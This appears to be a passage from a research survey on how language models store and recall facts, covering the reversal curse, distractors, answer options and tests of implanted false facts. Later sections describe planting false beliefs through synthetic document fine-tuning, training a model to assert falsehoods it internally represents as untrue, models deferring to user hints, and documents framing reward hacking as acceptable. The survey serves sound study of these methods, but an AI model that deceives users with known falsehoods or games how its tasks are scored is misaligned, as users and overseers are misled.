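The models did better on a fact they had to infer than on one stated directly, because the inferred fact kept the names in their original order. They also did worse when the names were reversed in relations such as "friend", where both directions use the same word, so the failures didn't come from misunderstanding the words.

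This rules out one explanation but neither of the two main ones, since order could affect either what a model stores or what it can recall. The text was also made from a few templates, and the researchers did not test reversal in models already trained on ordinary text.

### Training with hidden words

Researchers have looked for training methods that avoid the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

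One such objective hides words and has the model fill them in using the text on both sides. If the hidden words are "Uriah Hawthorne", the model has to predict the name from the title that comes after it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tests what two models learn this way. One fills in blanks, and the other works from left to right but is shown a copy of the sentence with words hidden, then writes the full sentence. Ordinary left-to-right training scored close to zero on reverse questions. The table shows the percentage of reverse questions answered correctly after training with hidden words.

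| Invented facts | Blank-filling model | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either model, first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column matters most. Models that never had to predict the first item never learned to produce it in reverse, even though they could see the whole sentence. Training with hidden words seems to work by teaching the second direction, which fits the idea that the two directions are stored as separate entries. Ma and colleagues' extra statements may have worked similarly, because "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" makes Alice the answer and describes Bob without naming him.

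Coda-Forno and colleagues then took 20 facts and measured the distance between the models' internal activity for each fact and for its reverse, at the point where the models give the answer. If a model had a single representation of the fact, the two should be close, but they remained far apart. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse. The classifier could not tell this apart from the difference between two unrelated facts in the left-to-right model, and mostly confused it with the difference between two facts about the same subject in the blank-filling model.

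These measurements are weaker evidence than the training results. The model is about to produce "Abyssal Melodies" in one case and "Uriah Hawthorne" in the other, so we should expect its activity to differ even if both answers come from one stored fact. The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier could detect only linear relationships, so it may have missed a more complicated one.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers a related explanation, arguing that models have trouble binding scattered information into single concepts, which leaves their representations inconsistent and entangled with one another. If so, a model may have no single representation of Uriah Hawthorne that it can use for questions in both directions.

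### Shared storage with unequal access

Masked diffusion models also learn by filling in hidden words, but they generate text by filling in blanks over several steps, in any order. They are much less prone to reversal failures. Zhu and colleagues trained one and found almost no gap between forward and reverse questions, with reverse questions about 4 per cent easier on average, though they call its training immature.

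Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain this with a one-layer model. Suppose the model has to fill a blank with A and can see B elsewhere in the sentence. The support that B gives to A is

support = α × Y

where Y is the strength of the stored association from B to A, and α is how much attention the model pays to B from the position of the blank. Y is the same wherever the words stand, while α depends on their positions.

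For example, suppose Y is 10. If α is 0.6 when the blank comes before B, the support for A is 6. If α is 0.2 when the blank comes after B, the support for A is 2, and the model would choose a wrong answer with a support of 3. In this precise sense, the model has stored the association but has trouble recalling it in the new order.

To test the theory, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion and left-to-right models on strings containing a lower-case letter followed by its capital, such as "d0D", with zeros as filler. The models never saw the capital first in training. The researchers then reversed the order and had the models predict the hidden lower-case letter. On strings of 10 to 40 characters, the diffusion models were right 34 to 56 per cent of the time, and the left-to-right models 0 per cent. Both scored at least 96 per cent in the original order.

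The theory also predicts that reverse accuracy depends on how a model represents position. The researchers compared three methods on strings of ten characters. The first mixes position into the stored content and gave 11.5 per cent reverse accuracy. The default method, which lets position affect only attention, gave 43.1 per cent. The third also affects only attention but makes the scores for the two orders differ by a fixed amount, and it gave 99.8 per cent. This is good evidence that difficulty accessing stored information can limit a model's recall.

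The same signs appeared in LLaDA, a large diffusion model. Fine-tuning it on statements about parents and children in one order also raised the probability of the right answer in the other order, though that probability stayed below the one for the trained order.

"Reverse" can mean a change in the order of the words or a change in which item the model has to predict from the other. Jeon and colleagues' models learned to predict the lower-case letter from the capital, and the test only changed the order of the letters. The experiment shows that one association can work in both word orders. It doesn't show that learning to predict B from A also teaches a model to predict A from B, and in a left-to-right model that second association may never form. Jeon and colleagues' apparent finding of one shared entry therefore doesn't contradict the two entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

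### What multiple choice can show

Calderon and colleagues' main evidence for a two-way link is that models can recognise the answers to reverse questions. But a model that sees the options doesn't need a reverse link. To pick Bobby Paterson's band from a list of four, for example, it can use the link in the direction it learned, recalling each band's bassist and choosing the band that matches.

Lin, Fu and colleagues provide the best test of this objection in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). They fine-tuned six models on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, then gave the models a description and asked for the name, with and without four options to choose from. The table shows the range of scores across the models, in per cent. Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent.

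| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The first row resembles the WikiProfile result, since the models could recognise names that they couldn't produce. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models understand that the name and the description are equivalent. The second row makes that hard to accept. Its facts also pair a name with a description, and the models could answer the open question, but they did little better than guess when given options. If they understood the equivalence, it should have helped them in both cases.

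A simpler explanation is that the models start from the names in the options and try to recall what they know about each. This works if they learned to go from name to description and fails if they learned to go from description to name. Lin and colleagues found support for this explanation when they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models began that fact with a name at least 70 per cent of the time. One of them, which had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him. The same model answered 91 per cent of the open questions about such facts correctly. A model can therefore make a false statement in a multiple-choice test even though it has stored the truth and can produce it when there are no options.

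In WikiProfile's reverse questions, the options are the subjects of the articles, so a model can go from each option to the item in the question. Even a model with only one-way links should do well. Both readings therefore predict the lack of a disadvantage in multiple choice, so this result doesn't favour either.

Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, but they didn't establish whether it holds for the leading commercial models. Some questions may also be easier in one direction for reasons unrelated to storage. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) suggests that models work better in the direction with lower conditional entropy, where the starting point leaves less uncertainty about what follows. This might help explain why nine of Calderon and colleagues' models did better in reverse when they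 had answer options.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would need facts whose order in training is known, and tests that a model can't pass by working forwards. Researchers could invent pairs of people, so that both sides of each fact are names, and train a left-to-right model on some pairs in one order and on others in both orders.

| Test | If there is one two-way link | If the entries are separate |
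|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice in reverse, after training in one order | Above chance | Above chance |
| Probability of the right name in reverse, without options | Higher than for a random name | No higher |
| Further training on reversed facts, half with the true partner and half with a swapped one | The model learns true pairs faster | It learns both equally fast |
| For pairs learned in both orders, retraining one direction with a new partner | The reverse answer changes too | The reverse answer stays the same |

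Berglund and colleagues have already run the second test, and the result favours separate entries, at least for GPT-3 after fine-tuning. They also cite research similar to the last test, which found that editing a fact inside a model in one direction does not change it in the other. The third test would be the most sensitive, because a link too weak to affect the model's answers might still make the right pairs easier to learn. The last test needs a comparison with pairs that the researchers leave alone, since any further training can damage what a model has stored.

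For facts that a left-to-right model has met in only one order, separate entries look like the better explanation. The question is still open for GPT-5 and the Wikipedia facts, because the model may have stored both directions and have trouble recalling one of them. Researchers could investigate further by taking a model whose training text is public and searching that text for facts stated in only one order. If the model can't answer reverse questions about those facts but can answer them about equally common facts that appear in both orders, it fails because it never learned the reverse. If it does equally badly on both groups, the problem is more likely to be recall.

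## How distractors change the wrong answer

A distractor is anything that can draw a model away from the right answer. It may be irrelevant material in the prompt, such as a sentence about another city before a question about a capital, or a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Most studies measure how much accuracy falls when researchers add distractors. To find the cause of an error, we also need to know which wrong answer the model gives.

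A model with a stored false belief should give the same wrong answer with or without the distractor. If retrieval is noisy, errors should appear only when the distractor is present and should reflect its content. A model that lacks the knowledge has to guess, and its guesses should follow whatever stands out most.

### The capital of Tanzania with a distractor

The invented figures below are for three hypothetical models, each asked for the capital of Tanzania ten times after each of two opening sentences. Both sentences are true but irrelevant to the question.

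| Sentence before the question | Stored false belief | Noisy retrieval | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dar es Salaam 10 | Dodoma 9, Dar es Salaam 1 | Dar es Salaam 4, Arusha 3, Mwanza 3 |
| "Arusha hosts the headquarters of the East African Community." | Dar es Salaam 10 | Dodoma 6, Arusha 4 | Arusha 8, Dar es Salaam 2 |
| "Mwanza is a port on Lake Victoria." | Dar es Salaam 10 | Dodoma 6, Mwanza 4 | Mwanza 8, Dar es Salaam 2 |

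A model's wrong answers change with the distractor both when retrieval is noisy and when the knowledge is missing. Only the first row, without a distractor, separates the two cases, because a model with noisy retrieval usually answers correctly when nothing interferes. Results from tests with distractors alone therefore can't distinguish them.

The first column is also ambiguous. A model that always guesses the largest city might keep the same answer when other cities are mentioned, just as a model with a false belief would. To tell them apart, we would still need to ask about other countries and about what the wrong answer would imply.

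### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

In the best-known early test, described in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, making many versions of each. OpenAI's Codex model, prompted to work step by step, solved 95 per cent of the original problems but only 72 per cent of the altered ones.

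No basic prompting method solved more than 18 per cent of the problems in every version. This figure can be low even for a model that rarely fails, because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that randomly failed on one version in twenty would get all 40 right only about 13 per cent of the time.

The model seems to have been able to solve the altered problems but sometimes failed to use that ability. When the researchers drew 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was right for 99.7 per cent of the problems. Accuracy was also lower when the distracting sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63 per cent) than when it was unrelated (81 per cent).

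Some wrong answers used information from the distractor. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the task is to work out her yearly spending on soap, which is $48. The distractor was an added sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model multiplied 8 by 10 and then by 12, and answered $960. With another, it answered $96, which doesn't use the 10, so a distractor can cause an error even when its content doesn't appear in the wrong answer.

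*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested models on maths word problems with added clauses that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, in one case by more than 65 per cent. For several models, accuracy barely improved even when the prompt contained eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause.

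### When the extra sentence might matter

A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have treated the clause about their size as a sign that they shouldn't count. People rarely mention a detail for no reason, and the numbers in school problems usually matter.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their altered problems, so the re-test used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117. In one rejected clause, a review changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which would change his score.

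On all 945 problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. On the 117 accepted problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

This is strong evidence that many of the supposed errors in such tests are reasonable readings of unclear questions. It isn't quite conclusive, because a language model selected which clauses to keep, and it may have removed some that mislead language models but wouldn't mislead a careful person. But when a second, more lenient judge kept 36 per cent of the problems instead of 12, the drop was still too small to detect.

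The same problem can arise with factual questions. If we mention Arusha before asking for Tanzania's capital, a model may treat the mention as a clue to the answer. A sentence about a city in another country, or about Arusha's climate, would be harder to interpret as a clue.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning gives a model more chances to recall a fact, but also to use a distractor. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in questions that also contained one to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of code. The answer was always 2. In the version with probability statements, every model was almost always right with little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. With five distractors,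 DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest replies to 30 per cent in its longest.

The researchers drew five replies to each question and ranked them by length. The short and long replies covered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the fall in accuracy. But a confused model may keep writing, so the confusion could be causing the length. Longer reasoning does seem to cause some of the fall for Claude Opus 4, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget. DeepSeek R1 didn't show the same fall in that test. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly.

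The written reasoning shows how some errors arose. Models identified the distractors and mentioned the simple answer, but then went back to the distractors. This resembles noisy retrieval because the right answer appeared in the reasoning but not in the final response.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 sets of tasks. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a misleading passage that another model had written for the question. The average score fell by 8 to 81 per cent, depending on the model and the distractor.

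The largest of these falls, 81 per cent, is so large in large part because the researchers used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The model, a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1, scored only 0.8 on one set of tasks when it saw the misleading passages. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the fall is 45 per cent.

GPQA, a set of hard science questions, comes closest to a test of stored knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it fell from 84.4 to 72.0 with a random document and to 69.8 with a misleading passage, so most of the drop didn't depend on the passage resembling the question. The published scores show only how many answers were wrong, but because GPQA is multiple-choice, researchers could check whether the new errors favoured the option the misleading passage suggested.

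In other settings, the content of the distractor matters more. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five open models with up to 14 billion parameters, keeping each problem fixed and surrounding it with other problems. Similar distractors did the most damage when they suggested a competing rule, as in puzzles where the model had to infer a hidden rule from examples. Similar distractors did little damage when names in the question showed which passage to use.

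Length alone seems to matter less. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems, and accuracy fell, though less for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 than for other models. Adding 600 tokens of filler instead had very little effect.

Models also differ widely in ways that size and reasoning training don't explain. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most models could still complete a short deduction when 32 irrelevant rules were added. At least three made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65 per cent accuracy with 64.

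### What a distractor does to a stored fact

A prompt can't erase anything from a model's parameters, so if a model reliably answers a question correctly but fails when an irrelevant sentence comes before it, the parameters must still contain the fact. We still need to explain how the sentence interferes with recall.

Distractors change the wrong answer partly because models tend to repeat words they have just read, which *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls contextual entrainment. For example, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes how a true but irrelevant fact can make "Tokyo" more likely when the right answer is "Beijing". *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that sentences related to the question have a stronger effect than unrelated ones.

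In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the model's score for the right answer, "Berlin", changed. The model uses this score to compute the probability of "Berlin".

| Sentence before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
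| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If the scores for all other words stayed the same, a fall of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" would divide its odds by three, and a fall of 2.3 would divide them by ten. In this example, a sentence about computers did almost as much harm as a sentence that stated a false answer.

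The sentence about Paris helped, probably because it made clear that the question called for a city. *Llama See, Llama Do* reports a similar case, in which a Llama model asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia came before the prompt, the model favoured words connected with Spanish. A related distractor can therefore improve recall of the right answer while making the model more likely to answer with the distractor's own content, and a test should record both effects.

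Kukreja and colleagues studied five older open models and found that adding an irrelevant sentence barely changed the information the models retrieved internally about Germany. When they replaced a model's internal state at the last word with the state from the same question without the distractor, they recovered an average of 97.6 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. This recovery is not decisive evidence, because the replacement state came from a run without the distractor and so already carried the answer.

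In a more informative intervention, the researchers stopped about ten attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, from using the irrelevant text. This recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy without supplying anything from a run that lacked the irrelevant text. At least in these models, the irrelevant text does much of its damage by interfering with access to what they have stored.

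### What wrong options reveal

Teachers and test developers have long used distractor analysis, in which they write wrong options to match known mistakes and count how many students choose each one. Suppose a question asks which of 0.4, 0.35, 0.125 and 0.3 is largest. A student who reads the digits after the point as whole numbers will choose 0.125. One who treats the decimals as the fractions 1/4, 1/35, 1/125 and 1/3 will choose 0.3. Neither mistake leads to 0.35, so a student who chooses it is probably guessing or has some other misunderstanding.

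Test developers also compare the answers of students with high and low total scores. A good distractor attracts weak students and few strong ones. If strong students favour a wrong option, the question may be ambiguous or the official answer may be wrong. The same problems can affect tests of language models. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports an audit of 827 items from a widely used test that disputed the official answer to 93.

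Models' wrong choices partly match students'. Liu and colleagues found that when models chose among lettered options, 49 to 59 per cent of their errors were the students' most common wrong answer. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately, the figure fell to between 39 and 44 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected by chance. The models made many more errors that way, so the two figures come from different sets of test questions. Still, some of the match seems to come from seeing the options side by side, which a stored misconception wouldn't require.

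Models don't always favor the distractor designed to mislead. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, they were no more likely to choose it than the other wrong options.

Which wrong answer a model picks can depend as much on who wrote the options as on what the model knows. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about early childhood behaviour. Each question had one wrong option written by a human expert and two written by a Qwen model. When the models erred, they chose the human-written option 22 per cent of the time and each generated option about 39 per cent of the time on average. The pattern was nearly the same for Qwen models and others. Testing whether a model has a particular misconception therefore requires several differently worded options that express it.

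### Replacing and reordering the options

We can replace a wrong option to test whether the model had stored that answer or just ranked it above the others. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Tanzania and chooses Dar es Salaam from a list that also contains Dodoma, Arusha and Mwanza. We then replace Dar es Salaam with Tanga and add "none of these".

If a question about Tanzania's capital leaves Dar es Salaam out of the options, a model that has stored it as the capital should choose "none of these". A model that has stored the right answer but recalls it unreliably should usually choose Dodoma, since seeing the name is a strong cue. A model that is guessing might choose any option. Without "none of these", the test would be misleading, because a model with the stored falsehood would have to pick another city and might pick Dodoma.

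Changing the order of the options shouldn't affect the answer. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) moves each option through every position and counts the questions on which the model's choice changes at least once. A model that always chose whichever option came second would change its answer on every question and be right a quarter of the time. The study found that changing the way questions were asked could make models less sensitive to order without making them more accurate, as we would expect if some models had settled on wrong answers.

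A wrong answer that a model gives whatever the order of the options is more likely to reflect a false belief, though the model may also keep choosing an option because its wording looks plausible. The model's confidence is not much help in identifying false beliefs. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested models on 40 subjects with the options in different orders. Where a model usually gave the same wrong answer in every order, several measures of its confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.89. Where its usual answer changed with the order, it was right only about 44 per cent of the time, but the original model stated a confidence of 0.85.

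### Separating the cue from the scatter

If a model's answers vary when we add a cue, some of that variation might have appeared anyway. Graham and colleagues separate the two with the split of entropy introduced earlier for rewordings:

total spread = part tied to the cue + scatter under a fixed cue

In their notation, G is the position a reply takes, V is the version of the prompt, and the split is

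H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

As before, the scatter is the average entropy within each version, and the part tied to the cue is the rest.

The example below has three hypothetical models, each answering one yes-or-no question 20 times in each of three versions. The right answer is no.

| | Neutral | User hopes for no | User hopes for yes | Total spread | Tied to the cue | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
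| Model P | 13 no, 7 yes | 13 no, 7 yes | 13 no, 7 yes | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Model Q | 20 no | 20 no | 20 yes | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Model R | 20 yes | 20 yes | 20 yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models P and Q are both wrong about a third of the time, with almost the same total spread. But model P is unreliable whichever answer the user hopes for, while model Q changes its answer only when the user hopes for yes. Model R is always wrong but shows no spread.

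Graham and colleagues applied this to 20 short questions, nearly all of them factual and many about popular myths. They asked each question in a neutral version and in two versions that each added a cue irrelevant to the answer. For example, when they asked whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker, the user hoped for a yes in one version and a no in the other. For another question, the cue was that five other AIs had said yes, or that they had said no. They drew 20 replies to each version, and a language model sorted each question's 60 replies into incompatible positions without seeing the cues.

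The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic hardly varied. Each took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. Their average spread was below 0.08. Two other models were fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples, one on insecure code and the other on cheating on tasks. Their average spreads were 0.54 and 0.64, and neither kept to a single position on any question.

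Wherever the spread was appreciable, the scatter was several times as large as the part tied to the cue. The real contrast is slightly stronger than this, because with 20 replies per version and two possible positions, random variation would add about 0.02 to the part tied to the cue even if the cue had no effect.

So for these models, most of the inconsistency would have appeared without any cue. The result may not carry over to standard models on harder questions, because nearly all the spread came from fine-tuned models and standard models answer these questions easily. A model's answer might be much more sensitive to a cue when the fact is obscure and the model can barely recall it. Graham and colleagues ran the test only once and treat it as a check on their main results. The measure also counts any change between versions, whether or not the answer moves towards the cue, so it can't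 replace looking at the answers.

### Deferring to a hint

Model Q may still be able to recall that the answer is no. A model can give the answer a user hints at even when it can recall the fact, and the result looks like noisy retrieval. In both cases, the error occurs only when the hint is present and matches the hint's content.

We should first make sure that the model knows the answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* screened each item under five option orders before trying to persuade the model to abandon its correct answer. Even this screening was slightly weaker than it seems, because the orders were random and two of the five were identical for 23 per cent of the items.

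We can then vary whether anyone endorses the wrong answer. The table gives predictions for a model that normally answers Dodoma.

| Text before the question | If the name distracts the model | If the model defers to the user |
|---|---|---|
| "Arusha hosts the headquarters of the East African Community." | Sometimes Arusha | Dodoma |
| "I'm fairly sure the capital is Arusha." | Sometimes Arusha | Often Arusha |
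| "My opponent in the quiz said Arusha and lost the point." | Sometimes Arusha | Dodoma |

The last sentence is the most useful because it names Arusha while implying that Arusha is wrong, so a model that still answers "Arusha" isn't deferring to anyone. We could also leave the user's hint in the prompt and ask which city an encyclopedia would list as the capital. A model that defers to the user can then answer "Dodoma" without contradicting them, but a model distracted by the name should still sometimes answer "Arusha".

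## Checking the tests on errors whose cause is known

When an ordinary model gets a capital city wrong, researchers don't know the cause, so they can't check whether a test has identified it. They can instead give a model an error of a known kind and see which pattern of answers follows. They did this in the reversal experiments, using invented facts to control what a model was trained on.

### Implanting a false fact

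In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts differed in how hard they were to believe.

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
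| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. They first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then turned this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, totaling about 20 million tokens. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models usually began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

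They compared this with two methods that take less compute. One put the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The other, AlphaEdit, changed selected weights to replace one stored association with another.

### Which falsehoods passed

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model relied on it, Slocum and colleagues used the test by consequences described earlier, asking for things that depend on the false fact, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the error in a passage stating the false fact, and having a second model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they applied a probe, trained on statements known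 to be true or false, to the model's internal activity.

| How the falsehood got in | Used in related tasks | Survives challenge | Probe reads it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Weights edited | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| Documents, plausible claim | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Documents, egregious claim | Less often | Less often | Less often |

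Answers that took neither side didn't count, so the results leave out any tendency to hedge.

A falsehood in the prompt can pass the test by consequences, but challenging the model revealed that it had not stored the falsehood. A model told to pretend that the false fact was true also did well on open questions but badly once it had to scrutinise its answers.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how many different prompts they used to write the training documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but the models trained on varied documents did much better on questions about consequences. So a model can repeat a falsehood reliably and still make little use of it elsewhere, and direct questions won't reveal this.

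Some of the egregious facts produced mixed results in a single model. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It seems to have kept the true law alongside the false one. On most measures, the probability a model gave the false answer before training accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts in how well the training worked.

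Slocum and colleagues tested six implanted facts in Qwen3-32B and found that longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, hardly weakened them. In Calderon and colleagues' study, by contrast, reasoning recovered many stored facts. Whether reasoning corrects an error may therefore help distinguish a false belief from a failure of recall. This is weak evidence, though, because reasoning might correct a falsehood learned from a few web pages more easily than one taught by 40,000 documents.

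The probe was the least demanding test, since it also classified prompted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter one on a smaller Llama model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained a classifier to tell them apart on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic. It identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model treated the identified facts as false. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the classifier may have detected traces of that.

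### Why editing the weights did worse

AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a store that maps subjects to objects. To implant the false claim that Rome is the capital of France, it links the model's internal representation of "France" to "Rome". Slocum and colleagues broke each description into single-sentence claims and made one edit per claim. The edits often implanted one aspect of a fact but not a coherent whole, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help.

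Part of the trouble is that AlphaEdit identifies the subject from the model's activity at the subject's last token, which also reflects everything earlier in the sentence. If a claim includes enough context to make sense on its own, the edit attaches to that context as well as the subject, but if the claim leaves the context out, the model can't connect one claim with the next.

The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which was built for simple replacements, not long narratives. Its failures are still useful here because an edited model has a few false associations and not much else. It should therefore fail a good test for stored false beliefs, and it mostly fails the test by consequences.

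### Asserting a falsehood while representing the truth

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, both a trained habit of answering wrongly and a false belief.

The researchers first trained the model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. It then gave wrong answers to questions it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general habit, not just a list of falsehoods. When a question came with options, the model still gave the true one a higher probability. We should expect this contradiction between its answers and its probabilities if the errors come from a trained habit. The probe gave a less clear result, as the wrong answers became harder to distinguish from the truth when the training answers were worse.

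They then took 12 recent events and invented a false outcome for each. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false outcome had happened. The researchers removed the instructions and the story before training. Models trained on either set asserted the false outcome. However, a probe showed that most models trained on the story-based answers ranked the false outcome above the true one, while those trained on the instruction-based answers ranked the true outcome higher.

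Models that give the same wrong answer can behave differently on unrelated questions. The more a model still represented the truth, the more often it gave harmful answers to such questions, and the instructed version was worse for 11 of the 12 facts.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested a different kind of compliance. It trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would act on any new fact placed there. The share of answers that used the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent on simple questions. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model performed nearly as well as models trained on documents about one particular fact, but it abandoned the fact more often when a user pushed back. Further training that rewarded the model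 for not mentioning the prompt improved its scores, but those scores are harder to trust because it may have learned only to leave out its source.

Even resisting challenge may not be enough to show that a model holds a belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) as acceptable. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. The researchers then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded such cheating. A prompt saying that cheating was acceptable stopped other bad behaviour from developing, so the implanted belief should have done the same, but it didn't. Models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading them.

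This may be better evidence about norms than about facts. The documents had to override an existing link between cheating and bad behaviour. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to create a new association, later training did follow it.

### Stored falsehoods that the tests miss

The test by consequences can also make the opposite error and miss a falsehood that the model has stored. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, notes from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes models that recall an implanted fact when asked directly but don't use it in other tasks. Finetuning on documents closer to the task helped. For example, a fact about European regulators might affect a programming task only if the documents discussed that kind of programming. Retrieval can evidently be unreliable for falsehoods as well as truths.

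*What happens when you train models on false facts* measured the same gap with probes. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on false instructions for baking cakes, its estimated probability for the main claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for related claims fell from 0.47 to 0.45. In a 3-billion-parameter model, both rose. Some related claims were only loosely connected to the falsehood, such as the claim that school curricula changed after the discovery of a dwarf planet. A model could reasonably give the discovery a high probability and the curriculum change a low one, so a fair test needs claims that follow closely from the falsehood.

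### Recall after specialised training

To study damaged access, researchers need a model that once answered correctly and no longer does. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced one by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, and then tested it on general knowledge.

| Test | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Open questions | 65.03 | 43.95 |
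| PopQA | Open questions | 19.30 | 11.60 |
| MMLU, non-medical subjects | Multiple choice | 64.82 | 65.51 |

These tests cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also asked some of the TriviaQA questions in both formats. Accuracy on the open versions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 per cent, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. But the fine-tuning consisted of multiple-choice questions, which gave the model practice in that format and weakens the result as evidence that the model retained the facts. Better evidence is that the model still ranked the first token of the right answer highest about as often as before.

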